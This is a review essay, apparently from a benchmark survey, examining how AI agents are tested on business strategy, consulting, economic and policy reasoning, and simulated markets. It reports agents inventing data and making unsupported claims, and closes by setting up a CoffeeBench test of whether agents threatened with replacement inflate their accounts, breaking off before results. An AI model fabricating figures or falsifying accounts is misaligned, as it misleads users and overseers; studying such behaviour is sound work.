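Cho and colleagues use an LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to check the agent's factual claims against the files it cited and to decide which moves the agent made and whether it reconciled the evidence. Only the conversion of those decisions into a score is deterministic. Cho and colleagues nevertheless describe their grading as deterministic and criticise other benchmarks for relying on model-judged answers, which they consider noisy and circular.

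Cho and colleagues run the judge at temperature 0, which makes its output less random, but it can still make the same mistake every time. Deciding whether a paragraph about bad weather makes the same point as the first Iridium move takes interpretation, and they acknowledge as a limitation that the grading needs semantic judgement. There is no obvious sign that the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, favours its own answers, since it came second to last of the eight models tested.

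The rubrics are a bigger problem, because a language model wrote each one in a single pass and the checks focused on whether the files supported a move, not on whether the analysts had made it. Cho and colleagues accept that the rubrics may have drifted from the conversations. To the extent that they did, the standard is a language model's version of what two experts said. The model-written rubrics also make Hedge-Bench a hybrid set, even though its raw material came from professionals at work.

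The judge's fact check is useful regardless of where the rubric came from. The judge found at least one unsupported claim in 88.7% of Sonnet 4.6's runs, against 36.6% of GPT-5.5's. When it discounted moves that rested on such claims, Sonnet's share fell from 67% to 55%. Not all of these claims were invented, since the judge had access only to the files that the agent cited and would also reject a true figure with the wrong citation. A portfolio manager would have to trace the figure whether it was invented or miscited.

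#### Quality or conformity?

Cho and colleagues define accuracy as closeness to what experts would do with the same material. Their Iridium results show a drawback of this definition. A Claude Opus agent argued that low-frequency signals get through bad weather, that this is why the L-band has an exclusive allocation, and that the allocation keeps competitors out of regulated safety services for 10 to 15 years. The rubric required only the point about reliability, so the extra reasoning received no credit, even though human reviewers found insights of this kind new and worth considering.

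An agent that gives a better argument instead of the expected one scores lower, although Cho and colleagues say the scoring doesn't penalise sound reasoning outside the rubric. The benchmark also doesn't test whether the analysts turned out to be right about the company.

The best argument for the method is that, according to Cho and colleagues, outside reviewers found that the analysts largely agreed on the main questions to address and disagreed mostly about the answers. If other analysts would choose the same questions, an agent that ignores an expected theme has probably missed something important. It is less clear that an agent has done worse work if it addresses the theme with different moves.

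Giving the tasks to a third analyst would help settle this. If a professional with the same folder and instructions scored 3.5, the agents' scores below 2 would show a real weakness. If the professional also scored about 2, the benchmark would mostly measure how much any two people's analyses differ. Cho and colleagues report no such score, so Hedge-Bench is better evidence of what agents leave out than of how good their judgement is.

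### KWBench: noticing what kind of problem it is

Hedge-Bench and BusinessCaseBench specify fairly clearly what the model should analyse, but a manager often has to work that out first. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models can do this with 223 tasks, 185 drawn from real professional incidents and the rest adapted from other benchmarks. The model gets raw documents and a normal-sounding request, with no hint that the obvious response is a mistake.

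In one task, a company has offered a job candidate $180,000 and can go up to $195,000. She says she has another offer at $210,000. The file shows that the market range tops out at $205,000 and that she has been in the hiring process for five weeks, though competitive offers usually move faster. Her interview questions were about workload, not pay. According to the reference answer, her claim may be a bluff, and the company should find out what she wants before raising its offer, because jumping to $195,000 would reveal its limit.

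Each task has five mandatory criteria, five for depth and five for excellence. An LLM judge marks each criterion separately. If an answer fails any mandatory criterion, it scores zero. Otherwise the score is

0.40 + 0.35*g* + 0.25*i*,

where *g* and *i* are the shares of depth and excellence criteria it meets. An answer that passes the mandatory part and meets three of the five criteria in each of the other groups scores 0.76.

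Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing the mandatory part of 27.9% of tasks, followed by GPT-5.4 with 21.1%. There were 107 tasks that none of the 16 models passed. Models did worst on tasks with a hidden conflict of interest or a bluff. For example, 67% of the financial-analysis tasks were passed by at least one of the eight leading models, but only 25% of those with an adversarial counterparty were.

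Maloo concludes that models have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it unless prompted. Opus 4.6's results give this some support. Even on tasks where it scored zero, it met about 60% of the depth criteria, so it was often doing careful work that missed a crucial point. But the same result would occur if the model couldn't handle that point even when told about it. Rerunning the tasks with a hint would distinguish these explanations, and Maloo lists this as future work.

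The zero-or-pass rule can also make failures look more complete than they are. A model with an independent 77.5% chance of meeting each of five mandatory criteria would meet them all only 28% of the time. A model could notice the bluff, decide to hold back its maximum offer, and still get zero because it named only one sign of a bluff when the rubric requires two.

Some of the mandatory criteria are debatable. In another task, a company with 50 employees has six months of cash left. It can cut everyone's pay by 40% or lay people off, and either option saves $328,000 a month. Forty-two employees have signed a petition for the pay cut. The rubric requires layoffs, on the grounds that the best people would leave after a pay cut and those with no other offers would stay. That argument is serious, but layoffs also drive good people away and the company had used pay cuts during Covid, so a chief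 executive could reasonably choose either option.

All 16 models scored zero on a task to write goals for the performance improvement plan of a disruptive engineer who had once sued a former employer. Such a plan normally gives an employee a last chance to improve, but in the reference answer it is preparation for a lawsuit. Sensibly, every goal has to be one that he can meet or fail alone, so that he can't blame colleagues. However, one of the depth criteria rewards the model for stating that the plan's true purpose is to build a record, not to help him improve. If a manager put that in writing, the engineer's lawyer could use it against the company.

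Practitioners reviewed the tasks for realism, but Maloo has no human test scores. The salary task shows that KWBench can catch a real and expensive kind of mistake. The overall result of 27.9% is harder to interpret because it reflects both such mistakes and points on which experts would disagree.

### Deccan AI: misleading evidence in the files

Consultants also receive files that contain errors, outdated figures and footnotes that contradict the main text. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) planted such problems in the tasks for *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*. Their company, Deccan AI, had experts write 70 consulting tasks, each with two to four files. Former consultants graded the answers from three agents, and a second person reviewed each set of marks.

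In one task, the agent must decide whether a fashion company should ship 4,500 containers from Shenzhen to Rotterdam under a fixed contract or at spot-market rates. The spot rate excludes fuel. A policy file lists an internal fuel price of $400 a ton but also requires the agent to look up the current market price, which is $620 in the reference solution.

| | With the $400 placeholder | With a market price of $620 |
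|---|---|---|
| Spot shipping before fuel | $4.950M | $4.950M |
| 8,100 tons of fuel | $3.240M | $5.022M |
| Spot total | $8.190M | $9.972M |
| Fixed contract | $9.900M | $9.900M |
| Cheaper option | spot market | fixed contract |

An agent that uses the placeholder makes a clear mistake, though one that would be easy to miss in a finished memo. But the correct answer is a close call. The two options cost the same at about $611 a ton, and Asthana and colleagues expect the price to vary between about $600 and $650. At $600, the spot market is $90,000 cheaper. A good consultant would probably tell the client that the costs are almost equal and that the choice depends on how much the client values a predictable price, but the task requires a single decision in fixed wording.

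Another task tests even less strategic judgement. The agent has to assess a call centre from a set of files. One of them, a policy note, corrects the industry benchmark for call length from 5.5 to 6.2 minutes, which cuts the centre's apparent gap from 1.3 minutes to 0.6. Finding the correction takes careful reading, but the prompt supplies the final recommendation word for word, so the agent doesn't have to choose one.

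Each task has about 15 pass-or-fail checks on average, and the grader also rates the answer from 0 to 3 on five qualities, such as accuracy, reasoning and presentation. To be accepted, an answer must pass at least 80% of the checks and average at least 2.5 on the ratings, with no zeros.

| Agent | Checks passed | Average rating | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 deep research | 60.2% | 1.89 | 15.7% |
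| Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research | 58.2% | 1.68 | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | 48.6% | 1.55 | 12.9% |

The difference in acceptance is only two tasks out of 70, which is too small to show which agent is best. On 45 tasks, the graders accepted none of the three answers. These agents are well behind the best current ones, so the acceptance rates are a poor guide to the agents a company could buy today.

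Calculation errors and invented data caused more failures than the planted traps did. Asthana and colleagues had a language model classify the graders' comments on all 210 answers. By its classification, 96 answers had calculation errors that carried through to later steps, 81 had invented data, and 47 missed a trap, with some answers counted under more than one problem. These counts are rough, because a simpler automatic check agreed with the classification only weakly. The comments on 27 of Claude's 70 answers also pointed to a failure to read the supplied files. An agent can't notice that files disagree if it hasn't opened them, and a better harness might do more to fix that than better judgement would.

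## How do benchmarks test economic and policy reasoning?

Suppose a government is considering subsidising health insurance. Its advisers need to find out how many people are uninsured, predict whether a subsidy would get more of them to enrol, know what existing law allows, and foresee who would gain or lose and how insurers would respond. Benchmarks mostly test these four abilities separately, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

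Unlike most strategy questions, economic and policy questions usually have an answer that doesn't depend on a rubric, such as a published statistic or the wording of a law. This makes them easier to grade, although some of the answer keys are still questionable.

| Ability | Benchmark | Source of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding economic data | EconWebArena | official and company websites |
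| Predicting the direction of an effect | EconCausal | published studies |
| Knowing what a policy says | PolicyBench, POLIS-Bench | government documents |
| Foreseeing what a policy will do | GPS-Bench | public records, coded by people |

### Finding economic data

In EconWebArena, an agent has to find economic data by operating a web browser. One task is to find the UK's annual inflation rate for March 2025, on a measure called CPIH, on the Office for National Statistics website. The agent has 30 steps to find the answer, which is 3.4%.

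To draft the tasks, Liu and Quan asked four language models for 50 questions each. They threw out questions that were vague, repetitive or dependent on a subscription, which left 120. They then found the page with the answer to each one and recorded the number. Adding two variants of each question, for example with a different country or period, brought the total to 360 tasks on 82 websites.

An answer passes if it contains the exact number and a link to the required website. The link is meant to show that the number came from the official source, but the check covers only the site's domain, so an agent that had learned the number in training could link to the home page and pass. Statistical agencies also revise their data, so the number on a live website can stop matching the answer key.

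In May 2025 the best agent, which used OpenAI's o4-mini, completed 46.9% of the tasks. Liu and Quan scored 93.3%, each working on tasks they had not seen before. They examined 64 of o4-mini's failures, most of which were problems with using websites. In 39 the agent couldn't open the site, find the right page or operate the controls. In 16 it took the wrong number from the right page, and in 9 it misread a chart or other graphic. The score also depended heavily on the harness, falling to 36.7% when the agent received a page's raw code instead of a structured outline.

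Current agents are much better than o4-mini, but they still have trouble collecting data in larger tasks. *FinDeepIndicator* (2026) tested whether agents could construct financial and macroeconomic indicators from scratch. The agents struggled most with the macroeconomic indicators, and data collection was the main bottleneck.

### Predicting the direction of an effect

Textbook economics questions, like those in STEER-ME, have answers that follow from stated assumptions. In real economies, the same policy can have opposite effects in different places. For example, if many employers compete for workers, a higher minimum wage makes labour more expensive and firms may hire fewer people. But if one employer dominates a town, it may limit hiring to keep wages down. A moderate minimum wage removes that incentive, so employment can rise.

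EconCausal tests whether models can take such differences into account. Lee and colleagues started with working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, that later appeared in one of eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times. The pipeline kept only findings that appeared in at least two readings, then added a short description of the setting. Three other models then scored each finding on six criteria, including whether the sign was right and whether the paper made a causal claim. About 27% of the findings failed, which left 10,490 from 2,595 papers.

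Economists checked a sample of the findings that had passed this filter and approved 86.6% of them. A finding could fail on any of the six criteria, so a rejected finding did not necessarily have a wrong answer. The economists rated the sign itself as at least mostly right in almost 98% of the sample.

The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Task 1:** The model predicts an effect from a description of the setting. One item is about a rise in the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 during a regional recession.
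- **Task 2:** The model also sees what a related study found elsewhere. For example, it learns how a higher subsidy affected insurance take-up in a field experiment in Jiangxi, China, and has to predict the effect in CommCare, a subsidised US insurance exchange.
- **Task 3:** This is the same as Task 2, except that the related study's result is false and the model gets no warning.

On Task 1, the best models predicted about 84% of the economics results correctly. Task 2 is more revealing, because a model that always copied the related study's sign would be right 70.1% of the time. The 19 models tested averaged 74.8%, which is only slightly better. Lee and colleagues also ran the same questions without the related study:

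| Task 2 questions | Without the related study | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All 415 | 75.1% | 74.8% |
| 291 where the two studies had the same sign | 83.3% | 87.7% |
| 124 where the signs differed | 55.8% | 44.3% |

The related study raised accuracy when the two results agreed and lowered it when they didn't, and the effects cancelled out overall. An unrelated study lowered accuracy by about 4 points in both groups, so prompt length doesn't explain the difference. An adviser who shows a model a study from another country may therefore get a worse answer when the difference between the countries matters.

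Not all models share this weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 80.6% of the different-sign questions correctly, compared with 66.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47.6% for GPT-5.2. All of these models are older than the current leaders.

Only 50 of the 124 "different sign" pairs go from positive to negative or the reverse. In the others, at least one study reported mixed results or no statistically significant effect. A small study can miss a real effect, so a result of "no significant effect" doesn't prove that the setting changed anything. Models predicted only 19% of such results correctly, which may partly be because they can't tell from a short description whether a study was large enough to detect the effect. But ambiguous labels don't explain the copying, because the related study lowered accuracy even more on the 50 true reversals, by 17 points.

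Describing the economic context raised accuracy less than the benchmark's purpose would suggest. On 273 of the findings, models were right 73.6% of the time with the description and 68.0% without it. Most of their success seems to come from predicting the usual effect of a given kind of policy.

#### How three economists did

Lee and colleagues also gave three economists ten questions per task. The table compares the economists' results with the average for 12 closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) on the same questions.

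| | Economists | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1, economics | 35.6% | 55.8% |
| Task 1, finance | 70.0% | 91.7% |
| Task 2 | 70.0% | 68.9% |
| Task 2, different signs only | 47.2% | 36.3% |
| Task 3 | 23.3% | 50.3% |

The fourth row is very weak evidence that economists are better at noticing when a finding doesn't carry over to a new setting, though they may well be. The economists gave 30 answers on Task 2, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points, which is more than their overall lead. The different-sign result uses only some of those 30 answers. Five of each economist's ten questions were the same for all three, so there were at most 20 distinct questions per task.

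The questions were also hard. The same closed models scored 77.9% on the full set for Task 2 but 50.7% on all its different-sign questions. Lee and colleagues did not match the questions to each economist's specialism.

On Task 3 the economists did about as well as random guessing among the four possible answers. But they had the same inputs as the models, including a false result presented as real. In practice, an economist who found a result surprising would open the study. The comparison can't show whether economists or models are better at this kind of reasoning, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that it does.

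### Knowing what a policy says

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PolicyBench, a set of almost 21,000 questions on 721 Chinese policies and 603 US federal ones. The set is hybrid because language models generated the questions at the memorisation level, while doctoral students in public policy, law and computational social science led the work on the other two.

| Level | Example | Models, US questions | Experts |
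|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | when a US–Philippines nuclear agreement took effect | 46–59% | 82.3% |
| Understanding | whether tribal entities can apply for a farm-department grant | 58–69% | 88.4% |
| Application | how much a local government pays when a project's cost rises | 66–77% | 90.1% |

The eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, did best on application, which is meant to be the hardest level. Bao and colleagues suggest that training after the initial stage improves reasoning more than recall of exact facts. That is plausible, but the levels are also marked differently. The first two contain only multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, while application also includes written answers. LLM judges mark these out of five, and each counts as much as five multiple-choice questions. A model that gets one multiple-choice question right, another wrong, and 4 out of 5 on a written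 answer therefore scores 5/7, or 71%. It would score 60% if all three questions counted equally.

The comparison with experts is uneven too. Four experts answered a sample of 120 questions with the policy documents open, while Bao and colleagues' explanation of the models' scores implies that the models worked from memory. Access to the text could explain part of the gap. More than a third of the benchmark's questions are about dates, article numbers and similar details, which any competent policy adviser would look up. Even with the documents, the experts missed 18% of the memorisation questions, which suggests that some of those questions are unclear.

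At least one published example has a reference answer that doesn't match the question as worded. The model has to calculate how much the local government pays for a $2 million disaster-relief project when the cost rises by 1.91% and the federal government covers 80%. The reference answer is $7,640, which is 20% of the $38,200 increase. But the question doesn't limit the calculation to the increase, so a model that took it literally would answer $407,640, which is 20% of the whole cost, and be marked wrong.

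#### When the text is supplied

*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) focuses on questions about a supplied text. Its 1,000 passages come from government documents, half in Chinese and half in English. A language model wrote three questions for each passage, one about finding and explaining a clause, one about solving a practical problem, and one about judging compliance. The set is therefore synthetic, though people checked samples of the material.

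DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 77% of its answers judged correct. Compliance was the hardest task, with average scores of 56% in Chinese and 60% in English. Yang and colleagues also measured how similar each answer was to the reference answer. Llama 3.1 8B's answers were the most similar, but it had the lowest accuracy, at 40%. It could apparently reproduce the language of a policy without answering the question.

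A benchmark can easily lose a distinction that matters in law. In one example, the question is what measures technology companies are *required* to take to popularise science. Under the relevant article, companies must run public science activities, but the law only encourages them to open their laboratories and production lines. Yang and colleagues present two answers as improvements, but both include opening these facilities, which a company could legally choose not to do.

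Yang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,500 of the benchmark's questions and tested it on the other 558. Its accuracy rose from about 53% to about 96%, far above DeepSeek-R1. This is weak evidence that a small model can master government work, because the split was random and each passage had produced about three questions. For roughly 97% of the test questions, the model would have trained on at least one other question from the same passage. Training also fitted the model to the kind of answer that scores well on this benchmark. In their own training experiment, Bao and colleagues avoided the overlap in source material by keeping all questions from one policy on the same side of the split.

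#### Applying rules to people's cases

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests something closer to an adviser's work. It has 459 scenarios about SNAP, the US programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. Policy experts validated the rubrics. Claude Fable 5 did best, with 71.7% of its answers correct. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated, even though it warns on the results page that no general-purpose model is good enough to trust with SNAP guidance.

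More recent models also have specific weaknesses. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, tested agents on preparing US tax returns. Claude Opus 5.5 made errors on the medical and dental deduction 5.2 times as often as it did on average. Access to official tax documents raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the main ranking measure by 7.3 points.

### Foreseeing what a policy will do

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses the US chip export controls of October 2022 to illustrate what models should predict. The rule barred exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, but it also affected companies and countries it didn't mention. Chipmakers lobbied for different thresholds, foundries and US allies changed their supply plans, and China responded with its own controls.

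The benchmark covers only AI policies. It draws on 1,233 laws, regulations and other instruments, and public records such as lobbying disclosures and company filings. People annotated 679 cases with the actors affected, what those actors did and whether they gained or lost. For each test policy, a model predicts whether it will pass, which of 34 types of actor it will affect, and whether each affected actor will gain or lose. The simulator also predicts how the actors will respond, for example by complying, suing or lobbying, but the main results do not include scores for those predictions.

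Le and colleagues test whether a model can predict which policies will pass. They use balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on policies that passed and on those that failed. The model scored 80% when given only the bill. A simple rule based only on the jurisdiction scored 86%, because some jurisdictions in the dataset adopt far more of their proposals than others. Also giving the model information about earlier political events raised its score to 89%, so the text of the bill contributed less than its circumstances.

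**Affected actors.** F1 combines the share of the actors a model named that were really affected with the share of affected actors that it named. A perfect score is 1. The best model without extra training scored 0.43, and a small model trained on earlier cases scored 0.62. Some of the errors may reflect gaps in the records, which capture lobbying and lawsuits better than private negotiation.

**Gains and losses.** Once the affected actors were known, models predicted who would gain and who would lose with an F1 of 0.77, averaged over the two outcomes. They were worse at identifying the affected actors, though an analyst would find that more useful. For example, chipmakers can predict without a model that an export ban will hurt them, but a government might overlook a foreign toolmaker that the ban also affects.

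Le and colleagues also tested having a separate agent play each actor, which did not improve accuracy. Independent agents scored 0.65 on gains and losses. Three rounds of communication raised this to 0.70, still below the 0.77 of a single model that considered all the actors together. In one simulation, agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed that the two companies work together to supply computing power to a US research programme. Both companies did contribute to the programme, Nvidia with $30 million and Microsoft with $20 million, but they were two of six firms that made separate commitments, not partners in a joint effort as the agents had proposed.

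#### Keeping the future hidden

A model trained on news from 2024 may remember what happened to a bill instead of predicting it. Le and colleagues therefore used a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data ended in September 2021 as their main model, and tested it on policies from 2024 onwards. Memory is an unlikely explanation for its success, but the headline results are weak evidence of what current models can do. A fairer test of recent models will come from 68 forecasts about pending policies, which Le and colleagues have set aside to check after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

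Live forecasting can already be used to test agents on economic statistics. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), agents estimated US economic indicators shortly before their official release. Over six months, the best agents were as accurate as Bloomberg's consensus of professional forecasters. Leaked answers can't explain this because the figures weren't yet public, but each indicator comes out only monthly or quarterly, so six months covers few releases.

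An agent that estimates economic statistics well may not estimate the effects of policy well. A benchmark can check an inflation estimate against the figure published later, but nobody can observe what inflation would have been without a given policy, so the reference answer for a policy's effect is itself an estimate.

### What is thinly tested

Cost-benefit analysis is the clearest gap, because none of these benchmarks requires a model to add up a policy's costs and benefits and compare them with the alternatives. That requires knowing the size of an effect as well as its sign. If a $100,000 subsidy scheme gets 10 more people to buy insurance, each extra enrolment costs $10,000, but if it gets 200 more, each costs $500. The correct answer in EconCausal would be "positive" both times. Two newer suites go beyond the sign. *InterveneBench* (2026) includes the design of causal studies, and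 *CausalVerify* (2026) is about verifying complete causal analyses. A cost-benefit analysis needs reliable estimates, but someone still has to put a value on the outcomes.

Distributional effects, meaning who gains and who loses, get somewhat more attention. GPS-Bench breaks down the effects of AI policy by type of actor, but records only whether each gains or loses. This is a crude measure even for the chip controls. In one simulation, China's government counted as a beneficiary because the controls strengthened its case for self-reliance, while Chinese chipmakers lost access to technology.

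*HouseholdBench* (2026) comes closer to the usual meaning of the term. In one of its tasks, a model receives a survey respondent's income, age, work status and expectations, and predicts the respondent's answer about how a change in taxes or benefits would affect their household. The task therefore tests whether models can predict the effects people expect, which may differ from the actual effects. In EconCausal, the "mixed" category includes policies that help some groups and harm others, and models identified only 35% of mixed results.

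Trade-offs between values are the hardest to test because there may be no correct answer. PolicyBench has more than 2,400 questions on the logic and values behind policies. One asks which part of Washington, DC's housing strategy conflicts with the goal of reducing reliance on government aid, and the answer is emergency rental assistance. A model can answer correctly without knowing how to weigh rental assistance against that goal. Yang and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for neglecting trade-offs and competing values, but none of their three tasks requires a model to weigh them.

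Policy briefs could provide a better test, since they usually contain recommendations. In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) collected 85 scientific papers whose authors had also published a brief for policymakers, and had models write briefs from the papers. The models' recommendations tended to be vague and poorly supported. But the scientists who did the research also wrote the reference briefs, and expertise in energy or health isn't enough to decide how much a government should spend on either.

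When models score policies directly, their scores depend heavily on the standard they apply. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), several models rated the EU's Digital Markets Act, a law that limits the power of large technology platforms, on five policy values. For civil and human rights, GPT-5.2 gave it 29 and Gemini 3 Pro gave it 53.75. For industrial policy, four general-purpose models gave it less than 5, while a model calibrated to the paper's rubric gave it 39. Grading models on agreement with that rubric would measure whether their ratings reflect the priorities of the people who wrote it. A better test might have a model recommend a policy, state which values the recommendation depends on, and explain how it would change if a minister ranked those values differently. Graders could check that reasoning without agreeing on the ranking.

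## What do simulated companies and markets measure?

The designers of a simulated market write the rules that determine how a price affects sales or how a research budget improves a product. A program can therefore compute the result of any decision, including ones the designers never thought of, and can rerun the same market with a different choice. Economists studying a real policy have to estimate its effects.

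This makes the grading exact, but a high score shows only that the agent made money under the simulation's rules, which may not resemble those of a real market.

### When the makers can compute the best decision

The three simulated businesses in EconEvals have the clearest grading. In the purchasing environment, the agent has to equip as many workers as it can within a budget. It sees a menu of deals, some with a minimum order or an upfront fee, but isn't told how effective each product is. After each purchase plan, it learns only how many workers the plan supports.

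A program generates each instance by drawing the products' effectiveness scores at random, sorting the products into categories and writing the menu. Products in the same category can replace one another, but the workers need something from every category. If *E*₁ is the total effectiveness of everything bought in the first category, and so on up to category *k*, the number of workers supported is

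(*E*₁ × *E*₂ × … × *E*ₖ)^(1/*k*).

In an invented case with two categories, desks and computers, an agent buys two desks, each with effectiveness 2, and three computers, each with effectiveness 3. The totals are 4 and 9, so the plan supports √(4 × 9) = 6 workers. Spending the whole budget on desks would support none. If the best affordable plan supports 8 workers, the agent scores 6/8, or 75%. Only the agent's best plan counts, so it can experiment without lowering its score. The easiest level has 12 products in 3 categories, and the hardest has 100 in 10.

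In the scheduling environment, the agent assigns workers to tasks without knowing which workers suit which tasks. After each attempt, it sees a few of the mismatches, which are pairs of a worker and a task that would both be better matched with each other than with their current partners. The score depends on how many mismatches remain at the end, compared with a random assignment. In the pricing environment, customers' price sensitivity varies over time in a regular pattern, and the score is the agent's profit over the last 50 of the 100 periods as a share of the maximum possible.

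On the hardest scheduling level, with 50 workers, GPT-5 scored 90.5 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45.7 and GPT-4o 3.2. Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, nearly saturated the hardest purchasing level with a score of 99.6. Fish and colleagues can make the level harder by generating larger instances.

In the records of the runs, models that did badly at scheduling more often proposed assignments with mismatches they had already seen. In 10 of the 12 easiest pricing instances, Gemini 3 Pro worked out how the market was changing and adjusted its prices in time, while GPT-5 adapted much less well. These tasks test learning from feedback. Business knowledge probably helps little, because the program draws the important facts at random.

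### Choices with no right answer

Managers also face choices in which two legitimate goals conflict. EconEvals (Fish et al.) covers these with "litmus tests," which measure a model's tendencies instead of its ability.

In one simulation, an agent assigns tasks to four workers for 30 periods. The best worker is 19 times as productive as the worst, but pay depends only on the size of the task. Giving the large tasks to the productive workers maximises revenue but makes pay very unequal, while equalising pay costs the company about 30% of its revenue. The instructions include both goals but give no weights for them. The score ranges from 0, if the agent pursued only equality, to 1, if it pursued only revenue.

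Such a score could come from confusion instead of a preference, so there are two checks. A competency score measures how well the model does when it has only one of the goals, and a reliability score measures how much its choices vary between runs. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.69, GPT-5 0.23 and Claude Opus 4.5 0.01, all with high competency. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.19, but each run scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. A company that relied on the average could get roughly equal pay in one run and a very unequal split in the next.

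Another litmus test has the model choose between $100 now and a larger sum later, and estimates the interest rate that best fits its choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and giving the user different names barely changed them.

Whether these tendencies carry over to other settings is less clear. Fish and colleagues found that the AI companies whose models favoured equality also had models that Americans rated as leaning further towards the Democratic Party. They saw the same pattern between older and newer OpenAI models. But the first comparison involves only four companies, and political slant is very different from staff scheduling.

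### Profit now or growth later

Back Bay Battery is a simulation that business schools use to teach innovation. The player runs a battery maker for eight simulated years. At the start, an established battery brings in about 80% of revenue and a new technology, the supercapacitor, brings in about 20%. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a limited research budget. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old battery almost regardless of what the player does. Supercapacitors need several years of research before they sell well, but their sales can then grow very quickly.

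Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, ran the simulation with 34 models (21 proprietary and 13 open-source) and compared the proprietary models with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. They rescaled total profit, total revenue, and final-year revenue from the new technology so that the worst run on each scored 0 and the best scored 1, then averaged the three.

OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the average student. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, released in mid-to-late 2025, did worse than the students and the earlier models. Models such as GPT-5 made good profits from the old battery but invested too little in the new one. In one case, GPT-5 paused all research on the new technology, citing its long lead times.

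Whether this was a bad strategy depends on the goal, which the instructions did not specify. Two of the three results that make up the score reward growth, and those two had a correlation of 0.76 across the models' runs, so a model that aimed for profit was at a disadvantage. Aiming for profit was still reasonable, and GPT-5 did relatively well on it.

Allen and McDonald tested this explanation by rerunning the simulation with instructions that emphasised the new technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly and still did worse than the smaller models had with the original instructions. The smaller models now overinvested and were fired much earlier in the simulation for making losses. A misunderstood goal seems to explain only part of the weakness. Telling the models exactly how they were scored would have been a cleaner test.

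The students are only a rough basis for comparison, because they were taking a course on this dilemma, which probably helped them, and they played at home without supervision. The models that showed the decline are now a year old, so the finding may not apply to current ones.

### A start-up with late and noisy feedback

In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), the agent runs a software start-up that begins with $1M and no customers. Its explicit goal is to have as much cash as possible after 500 days. The agent writes Python programs to query the company's databases and to use 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large clients.

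Two other benchmarks have almost the same name. Turing's CEO Bench tests whether models can produce finished documents. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for 13 scenarios in which a model moves capital between business units. The model's plan is scored by fixed rules that compare it with strategies the makers consider acceptable, so this benchmark is closer to a test with an answer key.

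In the start-up, each customer has a hidden maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality that rises with the price. Customers subscribe if the product is good enough for what it costs, and they reconsider when the next bill is due. An agent that cuts customer support therefore saves money at once but sees the cancellations weeks later. Rivals respond to improvements by raising customers' expectations, so part of the benefit of any improvement soon disappears.

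Chen and colleagues ran each of 16 models three times and ranked them by their best run:

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63M | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31M | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40M | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37M | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03M | 2 |
| Simple program with fixed rules | $15.76M | not reported |

Only the top three models finished any run with more money than they started with, and four others went bankrupt in every run. Ranking by the best run makes the models look better than they are, because a business owner using one would not get to choose the best of three attempts. Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's three companies failed around day 190.

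Final cash is also an incomplete measure of a company's value because it leaves out what current subscribers will pay in the future. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol had wound its customer base down to zero by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost all its customers even earlier. Both still ended with money in the bank, whereas Claude Fable 5 kept its customers until the final week.

The harness also affected performance. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each did worse in their own developer's coding tool (Claude Code and Codex, respectively) than in a minimal harness that Chen and colleagues wrote. Both models took far fewer steps per simulated day in the coding tools.

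### Markets full of other agents

The start-up's rivals follow fixed rules, but in *CoffeeBench*, by Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), language-model agents run every company in a small coffee trade of two farms, two roasters and two retailers. The agents send messages, make offers and extend credit for 90 simulated days, and each tries to maximise its own company's net income. The model under test runs one roaster, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five companies.

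| Model running the roaster | Average net income over three runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 |
| Simple program with fixed rules | $3,163 |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 |

The gap between the top two models is smaller than the variation between Sonnet's own runs, so it doesn't establish which is better. Both sold their coffee at high prices, but only Sonnet also bought its beans cheaply, paying about $4 a kilogram when the other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues point out that much of its lead was money taken from the farms, which had only two roasters to sell to. The roaster's owner would be happy with that, but in a market with more buyers, the same hard bargaining might just drive suppliers away.

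#### Do targets lead agents to inflate their accounts?

Human managers sometimes falsify accounts to meet a target. To see whether agents do something similar, Sugiura and colleagues told the agents running both roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or be replaced. The instructions added that no other measure mattered and that the agents could choose their own methods. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster and various models ran the other.

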